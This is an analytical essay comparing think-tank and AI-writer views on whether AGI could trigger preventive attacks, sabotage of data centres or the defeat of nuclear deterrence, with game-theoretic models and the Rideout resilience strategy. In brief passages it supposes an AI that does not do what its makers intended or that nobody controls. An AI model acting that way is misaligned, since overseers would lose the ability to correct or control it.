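In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied these conditions to three scenarios. They concluded that preventive war was unlikely overall, but more likely as a way to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this conclusion.

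The finding about monopolies is striking because most public discussion concerns the country that is behind. One possible explanation is that a country with AGI would know what it had to lose and might have new ways to attack, while a country without it would have to attack a stronger rival using uncertain intelligence. If so, an American government that won the race might be more dangerous to China's AI programme than a losing Chinese government would be to America's.

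In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (July 2025), Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Lily Hoak judge that AI probably won't cause a major war. In his chapter, Mueller sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. Many people in the AI industry are telling leaders that it does, so the exception is important.

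Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, points out that teaching officials how powerful AI could become may make them more likely to attack, but saying nothing would leave them unprepared. Mueller advises the country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential. He admits that companies seeking investment have good reasons to oversell it, and that the US government has a relatively small voice. The government could at least avoid language like SCSP's promise of American "domination".

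### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

Mueller calls his defensive approach "protect and preempt". A country can hide, strengthen or defend its AI facilities, or build spares, so that an attack would probably fail. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed and hardened data centres if AGI depends on enormous computing power. If an attacker had to destroy 40 sites instead of four to delay a project by a year, the operation would have to be much larger and more obvious. But the defender has to pay for these measures in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected.

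The approach can also include striking the rival's weapons before it uses them. This is much riskier than building spare data centres because the rival might see the strike as the start of a war.

Under "threaten and respond", a country tries to deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. This may be cheaper, since the United States already pays for armed forces meant to deter China. But a threat to destroy one Chinese data centre for every American one might not work. Mueller and two RAND colleagues compare this to chess, in which a losing player may give up a rook to take the queen. A larger threat would deter more if China believed it, but China might doubt that an American president would risk a war over a damaged computer. The threat also fails if nobody can tell who did the damage.

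The "reassure and reward" approach makes peace more attractive. The United States and China could share some technology, let each other see more of their AI work, or cooperate against shared dangers. MAIM, the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, goes further by leaving data centres open to sabotage. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and foreign governments will notice whatever confirms their suspicions. Benefits work best if they continue only while both sides behave well.

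A government can combine the approaches, but some of their measures conflict. It cannot both protect its data centres fully to discourage attack and leave them exposed to reassure China. Sharing technology may make China less afraid but also more able to attack. Mueller therefore favours measures that help in one way without doing much harm in another. The clearest example is better tools for tracing cyberattacks, which support retaliation and could also keep a government from blaming the wrong country.

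### Is it safer to go faster?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in the same volume that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than nuclear weapons because satellite images show how many missile silos a country has, but not what a program can do.

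Kreps therefore thinks moving quickly could be safer, provided governments can follow each other's progress. Outsiders would have to see signs such as test results and the amount of computing power in use, though governments would not need to publish their models. She also expects AGI itself to help. For example, a president could use it to forecast how the other side would interpret a blockade before ordering one.

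Brundage thinks speed is the danger, and argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Outside testers now often get days or weeks with a new model, while two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. In a military race, the same pressure could lead governments to trust automated weapons they do not understand. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which two countries' automated systems respond to each other too fast for people to stop the fighting. He also fears that a government might strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

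Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they assume different timelines. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so racing could remove many years of uncertainty. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. On his timeline, racing could shorten the wait only a little, and there is not much time to agree on rules.

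Whether speed helps depends on how much it raises the annual risk of war. A slow path lasting 20 years with a 1 percent annual risk would carry a total risk of about 18 percent. A five-year race would be safer only if its annual risk stayed below about 4 percent. Neither author gives figures like these, and nobody has a good way to estimate them.

Kreps and Brundage both want governments to see more of each other's AI development. Kreps suggests tracking computing power and energy use, and Brundage wants inspectors to verify common safety standards. But a race gives each country a reason to hide its progress, as Kreps concedes when she compares openness to a prisoner's dilemma. A fast, secret race, such as one built around SCSP's proposed computing cluster on a military base, would pose the dangers that worry them both.

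Openness could also make an attack more likely if it showed that America had a disarming weapon. Chinese leaders might wait while they were unsure, but convincing test results might persuade them to attack. Kreps's argument is strongest if, as Fearon expects, openness would show that AGI's military powers were limited.

### Why each side might choose sabotage

In his 2026 RAND paper, Philip Root models the AGI race as a game, beginning with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The table shows invented payoffs for such a game, with the United States' first in each pair and China's second.

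| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging China and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging too and 0 by cooperating. China faces the same payoffs, so both sabotage and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing its choice alone.

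Root then adds wonder weapons, which make the competition worse. In the illustration, a country that sabotages a cooperative rival also gets a wonder weapon, which raises its payoff from 4 to 14 and lowers its victim's from 0 to -10. The gain from sabotaging a cooperative rival grows from 1 to 11. This happens even if the weapon would never exist, as long as both governments believe that it would.

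Repeating a prisoner's dilemma often helps the players cooperate, because each can punish the other later. With the payoffs in the table, the threat of permanent mutual sabotage could sustain cooperation if the chance of another round was always at least one in three. With the wonder weapon, the chance would have to be about 85 percent. If the weapon ended the contest, there would be no later round for punishment. In Root's model, repetition instead adds to the competitive pressure, as does the option of a preemptive strike.

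Shared dangers can make cooperation more attractive. Root adds the risks that people will misuse AGI, that it will spread to more groups, or that it will not do what its makers intended. Suppose these risks lower each country's payoff by 2 whenever either one chooses sabotage. Against a cooperative China, the United States would now get 3 by cooperating and 2 by sabotaging. Against a hostile China, it would still do better to sabotage, losing 1 instead of 2. The two countries could settle into both cooperating or both sabotaging, and the United States should cooperate if it thinks China is more likely than not to do so. With the wonder weapon, the reduction would have to be more than 11 to have this effect.

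*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a similar change between building nuclear weapons and using them. If both countries can retaliate after any attack, both prefer peace and will keep it as long as each trusts the other to do the same. A government that thought its rival had found a safe way to strike first would lose that trust.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, make the role of belief explicit. In their RAND model, each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by doing less to reduce risk. A country will accelerate against a cautious rival if

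(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Here *A* is the value of getting AGI first, *B* is the value of getting it second, *x* is the cautious country's chance of winning, and *c* is the harm both countries suffer if either accelerates.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 30 percent. Acceleration is then worth 12, so a country will hold back if it expects a shared harm of 20 and its rival is also holding back. If its leaders come to believe in a wonder weapon that raises *A* to 300, acceleration is worth 52 and they will race, even though the technology has not changed.

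Fear of the shared harm also does not deter a country that thinks its rival is already accelerating, because that country expects the harm either way. A false report that China is racing could therefore be enough to make the United States race, and China might then race too.

Cooperation also depends on how soon leaders expect AGI. When Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose a lasting pace, cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, because each country has more time to enjoy the ordinary benefits of careful development. Where racing would otherwise be the better choice, the advantage of going slowly has to be nine times as large to sustain cooperation if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is 50 percent instead of 10 percent. So a belief that AGI is imminent could undermine an agreement that would otherwise have survived for years.

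These models explain incentives and do not estimate the chance of war. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, AGI is certain to arrive, both governments judge its benefits and risks in the same way, and neither can bomb the other's data centres. Real leaders may disagree about any of these points, even within one government.

Leaders' incentives also vary with the problem. Chase and Marcellino of RAND examined American and Chinese incentives across five national-security problems. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, they found a risk of an AGI arms race but also ways for the two countries to manage dangers together. A government that wants to beat China to a new weapon may still want China's help to stop terrorists from making a virus.

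### Riding out the transition

In nuclear strategy, to "ride out" an attack is to absorb it before retaliating. A government that knows that enough of its weapons will survive does not have to fire at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller apply this Cold War idea to AI in Rideout, their April 2026 strategy of resilience and countermeasures.

The strategy would make both sides' beliefs matter less. Chinese leaders who feared an American AGI would gain less by attacking it. American leaders who feared a Chinese AGI could rely on defences, so they would have less reason to bomb Chinese data centres on the basis of an uncertain report.

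According to an anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller criticise plans that depend on five things: the United States reaching AGI first, gaining a large advantage quickly, keeping it, avoiding attack on the way and coping with the disruption at home. Even if each had a 70 percent chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of all five would be only about 17 percent.

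They propose a Strategic AI Response Agency to develop countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for dangerous uses of AI. The review questions their claim that the strategy would be relatively cheap, since it calls for new agencies, backup infrastructure and better defences. It also notes a tension between their doubt that spies could tell when a rival was near AGI and their expectation that spies would spot new AI-enabled weapons in time. Spotting weapons does look easier, at least when they need factories and flight tests, but a cyber weapon might give no warning.

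China could also misread the preparations, because a country that buries its data centres might be protecting itself or getting ready to attack and survive the response. Mueller's chapter makes the same point about reassurance in general, so the United States would probably have to combine Rideout with some openness about what it was building.

The review's most serious objection is that AGI might improve itself so fast that resilience would only postpone defeat. If a Chinese AGI and an American one started level, but the Chinese one doubled its abilities every three months and the American one every year, the Chinese AGI would be 64 times as capable after two years. The American AGI could then be unable to design countermeasures in time, even with all its data centres intact.

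The best reply is that a country can deter a rival without matching its AI. It needs enough of its nuclear weapons to survive an attack, and an AI that is 64 times as capable does not make a missile fly 64 times as fast or a submarine 64 times as easy to find. Michael Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that abilities will improve unevenly and many discoveries will take years to test and manufacture. His proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", combines resilience, mutual promises not to attack, and enough continued investment in AI to keep the United States from falling far behind. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also treats resilience as part of competing well.

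This reply depends on a forecast that a self-improving AGI would not find a fast and reliable way to disable nuclear weapons. If it did, neither hardened data centres nor an industry only slightly behind would help. But attacking China's AI programme to prevent a defeat that might never come could start a nuclear war now.

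## Are think tanks more cautious than AI writers, and why?

National-security think tanks only partly deserve their reputation for writing about AGI more cautiously than the AI community (people who work at AI companies or study the risks of advanced AI). The boldest claim about nuclear weapons does come from a former OpenAI researcher, but OpenAI's own paper on international security avoids predictions, and some think-tank authors promise as much from AGI as anyone in Silicon Valley.

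### The claims side by side

Leopold Aschenbrenner published Situational Awareness in June 2024, eight months before RAND's paper on wonder weapons. He expected superintelligence to act as billions of automated scientists and engineers, which could do decades of military research in a few years. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

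Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison leaves out the hardest part of the problem. Aschenbrenner addresses that part separately, writing that superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 as evidence that good missile defence is possible. Defenders stopped 99 percent of about 300 missiles and drones, but the remaining 1 percent could have destroyed three Israeli cities if they had been nuclear.

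Oscar Delaney of IAPS assigned probabilities to the theory of Hendrycks and colleagues that rivals would sabotage a bid for superintelligence. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to bring down its government or end its status as a great power. If so, he gave a 60 percent chance that China would delay the American programme by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen.

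Delaney's 70 percent is the chance that China would *expect* to lose its power, which is not quite the same as the chance that it would lose it. He lists several reasons for doubt, including that even a superintelligence would have difficulty overcoming nuclear deterrence, since dozens of warheads might survive. But he says he does not endorse every reason on his list, so this one may not be his own conclusion.

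Govind Pimpale, the blogger who described a disarming strike in the mid-2030s, made a shorter case in the newsletter AI Frontiers in June 2026. Pimpale argues that nuclear deterrence has lasted because a disarming strike costs too much, not because it is physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender spends more than the attacker on every exchange. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, the defender can afford to keep building interceptors.

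Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper, but the company accounts he cites support a smaller saving. At two rocket companies, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administrative work such as finance and contracts another 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all this work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. To reach ten, AI would also have to cut the cost of building and launching the rockets by between two-thirds and four-fifths, and some of that cost is welding, assembly and materials. However, Pimpale also expects AI to make components cheaper, and to save more in the defence industry, where paperwork and security clearances raise prices.

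OpenAI's contribution is much more guarded. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) say they avoid predicting timelines or what AI will eventually be able to do. They give the example that if undersea sensing advanced ten times faster from 2030, then by the time the Navy deployed its last Columbia-class submarine, the science would be fifty years past the level expected at the end of that submarine's life. They use this example to show why AI's effect on military science matters, but list that effect among the things nobody yet knows.

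*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post for readers who take superintelligence seriously, asks whether a large American lead in AI would undermine nuclear deterrence. Its answer for China is "Probably not."

The table compares these texts with three from the think tanks.

| Text | What AI will or might do | Condition | How soon | Mechanism | Nuclear retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
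| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | Superintelligence *will* give a decisive military advantage | A lead of one to three years, perhaps only months | Within years of superintelligence | Decades of weapons research in a few years | The leader could *probably* prevent it |
| Delaney, IAPS | 70% chance that China would *expect* to lose its power | Only the United States has superintelligence | No date; a takeoff of months to years | Automated AI research widens a small lead | A reason to doubt dominance |
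| Pimpale | A disarming strike *could* become realistic | A large lead in AI | Mid-2030s | Much cheaper satellites, drones and interceptors | The leader *could* prevent it |
| Pruet and colleagues | AI *may* make submarines easier to find | AI greatly speeds up military science | No prediction | Better undersea sensors | Uncertain |
| *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* | The United States would *probably not* overcome China's deterrent | China keeps its own AI industry | No date | Deterrence buys time to improve nuclear forces | Secure for China, less so for others |
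| Mitre, RAND | AGI *might* enable a decisive wonder weapon | AGI arrives | No date | A cyber strike, for example | Not discussed |
| Fearon, for RAND | AGI is *not likely* to make a disarming strike reliable | The rival protects its forces well | Date not critical | Complexity, no rehearsal, countermeasures | Survives |
| SCSP memo | The United States *could* secure dominance for a century | The government adopts SCSP's plan | Next level of "AGI" in 2025 | Government AGI projects and investment | Not discussed |

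### Bold think tanks and careful AI writers

The contrast between cautious think tanks and bolder AI writers partly holds. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably defeat a nuclear deterrent, and none of the RAND, CNAS or SCSP writers compared here goes that far. Mitre and SCSP do not discuss retaliation, Stokes thinks dominance would not follow automatically, and Fearon expects deterrence to survive.

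The contrast between think tanks and AI writers is much weaker for general claims about AI and power. SCSP's promise of a century of dominance is as bold as anything in Aschenbrenner's essay. Drexel writes in a CNAS report that AI "promises to revolutionize warfare even more fundamentally than nuclear weapons". Fearon, in Kreps et al., groups the CNAS report with the AI writers, quoting that line as an example of a claim people routinely make and citing Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks et al. in the same footnote.

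CNAS has also published the opposite view, reposting a commentary from The Dispatch. *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that nobody knows how to define AGI, whether it is possible or whether humans could survive it. Armed forces also publish bold claims. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, describes a debate in which AGI is presented as the "ultimate asymmetric weapon", exceeding even the precedent of nuclear weapons.

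Pimpale belongs to both groups. He worked on reinforcement learning and AI evaluations before becoming a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The foundation republished the opening of his article four days after it first appeared. Since he works there, the republication does not show that the foundation independently examined his argument and agreed with it.

Writers who doubt AGI's power can also be confident in their predictions. In the body of his chapter, Fearon writes that AGI is "not likely" to make a disarming strike dependable. His conclusion begins more firmly: "AGI will not lead to repeal of the nuclear revolution". Read alone, that sentence is as confident a prediction as Aschenbrenner's, in the opposite direction. OpenAI's paper is more cautious than either because it leaves the question open.

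### What "might" can mean

A writer who says AGI "might" bring dominance may think it unlikely, may not want to say how likely it is, or may be describing what would happen if AGI existed. Readers often confuse these meanings, although they call for different responses.

Fearon calls the probability low but gives no number. Mitre gives no probability, so a senator who heard that AGI "might" enable a wonder weapon could have taken it to mean 2 or 40 percent. The CIA had the same problem in 1951, when its analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

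Stokes's claim is conditional, since he asks readers to suppose that AGI exists. Aschenbrenner's most confident claims are also conditional on superintelligence existing and one country being well ahead, so someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away could accept them all. Pimpale's claim also depends on a large lead.

Two writers can also sound very different and still agree on the overall danger. Suppose one thinks there is a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2035 and an 80 percent chance that it would then defeat nuclear deterrence. The other thinks AGI is 80 percent likely by then but would have only a 20 percent chance of defeating deterrence. Both put the overall chance that AGI defeats deterrence at 16 percent. But the first should mainly want the government to watch for signs of AGI, while the second should mainly want it to find out which nuclear forces AGI could threaten.

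Some apparent disagreements come from different assumptions about the size of the American lead. Aschenbrenner imagines a lead of a couple of years, while *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that China will have its own AI industry and so stay closer. Both could be right given their assumptions. To choose between them, a government would need to know about chips, spies and research laboratories as well as submarines.

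The word "decisive" is also ambiguous. Delaney defines a decisive strategic advantage as one that would make the United States almost certain to win, though it might still lose cities. An "overwhelming" advantage would let it win with almost no losses. Aschenbrenner claims the larger advantage, since he says the leading country could destroy a rival's military power without significant casualties.

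### Why the writers differ

A text's purpose seems to affect its caution more than its audience does. Mitre was careful when speaking to senators, but SCSP also wrote for officials and promised them domination. Aschenbrenner wrote that "the United States must win", and SCSP wanted the new administration to adopt its programme, so both had reason to make the potential gains look large. RAND does not advocate specific policies, so it has less reason to make dramatic claims.

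Officials may also respond better to bold language. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national-security figures, one of whom said the problem was "a visceral belief gap" rather than a shortage of information. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. An author competing with those two messages for attention may be tempted to leave out qualifications.

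Review can make an author more cautious, but it doesn't explain all the differences in caution. Fearon's chapter is cautious even though its editors changed little, and OpenAI's paper, which did not go through RAND's review, is more cautious than most of RAND's work. An AI company also has commercial and political reasons not to say that its product will overturn nuclear deterrence.

One headline suggests that RAND may be bolder in its less formal outlets, though that is thin evidence. Its *Research and Commentary* page advertises a newsletter post titled "Time Allowed for Adaptation in Nuclear Strategy—That Won't Hold for AGI". When Mitre and Predd launched the newsletter, they called it an experiment in sharing "insights, hypotheses, and ideas" and said it would not replace RAND's longer research.

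Training in deterrence theory teaches people to ask what the other side will do next. Fearon suggests a countermeasure to almost every threat from AGI. Aschenbrenner writes that better sensors could find even the quietest "current" submarines, but says much less about the submarines, decoys and hiding places that a frightened rival would build. He could reply that the rival would have no time to build them.

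Writers can think this way without a degree in political science. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* works through decoys, backup command posts and China's roughly 600 warheads. It estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, because the defender cannot know where the missile will be launched and has to spread its interceptors around the whole planet. On China, the post reaches nearly the same answer as Fearon. SCSP had far more national-security experience to draw on but did not consider nuclear retaliation. Knowing about deterrence therefore seems to make writers more cautious only if they apply that knowledge to the question.

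Assumptions about speed explain more of the difference in caution than any other factor. Mueller and Brundage wrote for the same editors in the same volume (Kreps and colleagues), but Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, while Brundage dates it to the end of 2027. Mueller concentrates on how deterrence could prevent an attack, whereas Brundage says an international crisis or worse is likely by default. Their backgrounds also differ, since Brundage came from an AI company and Mueller from RAND, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of speed. But Brundage's alarm follows directly from his belief that the strategic situation could change within weeks or months.

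Since then, some forecasts have moved towards Brundage's. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind "AI 2027", reports that all its forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Such an AI would come close to meeting Mueller's definition of AGI, which requires a system that can improve itself. If the forecast is right, Mueller's date was several years too late.

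But the forecast is about AI research, and a country could automate that research years before it could find every enemy submarine. Participants in a roundtable described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) wanted to judge advanced AI by abilities such as automating research or shaping military outcomes, instead of by benchmark scores. Several noted that experts' predicted timelines have shortened, and they recommended planning early.

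Dated forecasts have the advantage that people can check them. At the start of 2028, anyone will be able to see whether Brundage was right, but the passage of time can never show that Mitre was wrong to say AGI "might" enable a wonder weapon.

### Which conclusions need slow progress?

If think tanks are cautious because they expect slow progress, some of their conclusions may not hold under fast progress. When AGI arrives is a separate question from how quickly things change afterwards.

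Fearon says his argument does not depend critically on how soon AGI or superintelligence arrives. He adds that an early arrival could be more destabilising, because governments might panic and malicious users might get the technology before anyone regulated it. Most of his case against a disarming strike would hold equally well in 2027 or 2047, because the attacker still could not rehearse the strike and an AGI could not predict the result of a coin flipped in private.

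Fearon's argument depends more on how quickly things change after AGI arrives, because he expects the rival to respond with decoys, hidden weapons and better communications. Suppose a new sensor would normally take ten years to develop, and the rival needs three years to build tunnels against it. If both start at the same time, the tunnels are ready seven years before the sensor. If AI cuts the sensor's development to one year, the rival's launchers are exposed for two years. Fearon acknowledges this problem for conventional missiles, saying that time lags could matter and that a defender would benefit from time to adjust.

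*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear deterrence mainly gains time, which helps only a country that can use it to improve its forces. China could do so with its own AI. Russia has a huge arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the post predicts that its economy and armed forces will become obsolete. The United States or China might then never need to disarm Russia, because they could outgrow it until it collapsed politically, as the Soviet Union did.

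That would be a way to dominate a nuclear power without destroying its weapons, and Fearon says little about it. His own example of North Korea is a good reason to doubt it would work. Its neighbours have been far richer for decades, but the Kim family is still in power. A country can be poor and isolated for a very long time without collapsing, and its leaders can threaten to use nuclear weapons if a foreign power tries to bring about a collapse.

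Other think-tank conclusions vary in how much they rely on slow change. Mueller's point that leaders act on their beliefs holds however fast AGI arrives, but hardening data centres takes years, so a sudden AGI would leave the United States relying on threats of retaliation. Mazarr's reassurance depends heavily on gradual change, since he expects superintelligence to come in a thousand small steps. Even if progress were fast, Stokes would be right that someone has to turn AGI into power, but the country in second place might not have time to catch up.

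Frelinger and Mueller designed their Rideout strategy to help whatever course AGI takes. That is a sensible aim when experts disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. But the strategy still calls for new countermeasures, which the government would have to develop before it needed them.

Pruet and colleagues offer a way to compare these positions. If AI's benefits grow smoothly with computing power, a country that is behind loses more by attacking the leader than by waiting. If abilities jump suddenly at some threshold, attacking becomes more tempting, because the leader might gain a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. They also describe an intermediate case, "spiky AI", which has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas such as cybersecurity. A country could then face a sudden danger to its networks while its submarines stayed safe for years.

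### The two groups overlap

The AI community helps fund think-tank work on AGI. Besides Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, the donors to RAND's AGI initiative include Good Ventures, Longview and Founders Pledge, philanthropic organisations that have also supported work on AI risk.

RAND says that donors do not influence its findings, and Fearon's chapter gives this claim some support. He argues that the military dangers of transformative AI are overstated, in a volume partly funded by donors who worry about the technology. Donations could still affect which questions researchers study, even if they do not affect the answers. Without these gifts, RAND might have published much less about AGI, including the sceptical work.

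People also move between the groups or help each other. Withers thanked AI researchers in his CNAS report on cyber operations. Pruet and colleagues cite RAND's work and interviewed Richard Danzig, who sits on RAND's board. Danzig told them that AI's effect on the military would depend mostly on how well the armed forces absorbed it, which is close to what Mitre told the Senate. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, Rodriguez (2026) brought the doubts of two national-security specialists to the audience of 80,000 Hours, many of whom work on AI risk.

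These links make agreement between the groups weaker evidence than it looks, because an AI writer and a RAND author who agree may have read each other instead of reaching the same conclusion separately. Delaney, for example, writes that a country with a large lead could develop "wonder weapons", a phrase Mitre and Predd had already made familiar, and his reasons for doubt draw on critiques by people at RAND.

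### When caution hides a danger

A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* complained that many national-security writers agree AGI is a big deal but refuse to consider its consequences, such as a country using AI to automate its factories and expand them exponentially. The complaint is unfair to Fearon, who allows for massive economic growth and explains why he thinks it would not overcome nuclear deterrence. It is fairer to writers who call AGI uncertain and then plan as if it will not come.

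"Unlikely" can also describe a risk that nobody should accept. A crash is unlikely on a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing, but no passenger would board it. Likewise, the Navy would want to know if there were a 5 percent chance that AGI would expose every American submarine within ten years. Pruet and colleagues make a similar criticism of defence planners, warning that if AI does greatly speed up science, the risks will grow while planners "take refuge in the seemingly conservative side of that uncertainty".

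Beba Cibralic of RAND argues in *The Strategist's Dilemma* (2026) that catastrophic and irreversible risks should limit which strategies are permissible, instead of being weighed against other factors. A government would discard any strategy that was too likely to end in catastrophe, then choose among the rest according to its national interests. This rule would count against ignoring AGI, racing recklessly, or bombing a rival's data centres. To apply it, officials would need at least a rough probability for each danger, and most of the think-tank texts do not give one.

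The best argument for restraint is that a confident claim can help cause the race it describes. Aschenbrenner writes that a treaty to slow AI development would be unstable, because each country would be tempted to race ahead and would fear that the other was about to do the same. Every official he persuades has a stronger reason to race, and so does every Chinese official who learns that Americans believe him. Pimpale warns that if major powers merely come to believe AI could defeat their deterrents, they may build more weapons, give themselves less time to decide, and target each other's AI and chip industries. A commenter on his article added that this could happen long before the mid-2030s, since it requires no new weapon.

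Writers can avoid this without staying silent by describing the same danger less provocatively. OpenAI's paper discusses what would happen to American submarines if sensors improved suddenly, while Aschenbrenner describes how the leader could use the same technology to find everyone else's. An American official who reads the first version may look for better ways to hide the Navy's submarines, and one who reads the second may want to build the sensors before China does. Chinese officials would know that the sensors could also find their submarines, but the first version would give them less reason to think the United States was planning to disarm them.

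### RAND's search for common ground

In March 2026, Predd and four RAND colleagues tried to reconcile the two sides in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs both an "ecosystem" in which people live alongside AI and still have meaningful control over their future, and a global security architecture that keeps competing countries stable enough to build that ecosystem. Each depends on the other, since frightened governments are unlikely to develop AI carefully, and an AI that nobody controls could upset any balance between countries.

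Predd, who helped to introduce the idea of wonder weapons, wrote the paper with Edward Geist, who has argued that computer science rules out a splendid first strike. They could write it together because its argument does not depend on their agreeing about wonder weapons. Someone who puts the chance of a disarming AGI at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent can both want a stable security architecture.

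RAND's AGI centre pursues the same aim more broadly. RAND's *Framing the Challenge* describes an effort to build "analytic common ground" that moves the debate from definitions to real-world effects. That would help with disputes in which people mean different things by AGI or "decisive", but less with the dispute about speed, where people understand each other and still expect different futures.

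A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published a Chinese version of the paper, stating that the views were the authors' own. In its summary of Predd and colleagues, the centre singled out the idea that both countries want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". One university's interest is weak evidence of what China's government thinks, but it is hard to imagine the same centre recommending SCSP's memo as a basis for cooperation.

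The agreement would be harder to maintain once governments had to choose a policy. People who think AGI is decades away may see no need to limit it yet, while those who expect it in 2027 may want emergency measures. Aschenbrenner shares the goal of keeping AI under human control, but he thinks the only real hope is for a US-led alliance of democracies to stay well ahead and impose safety rules on everyone else. China would have to accept rules written by a rival that he expects to have "complete dominance" over it. Predd and colleagues say both countries want to avoid that kind of future.
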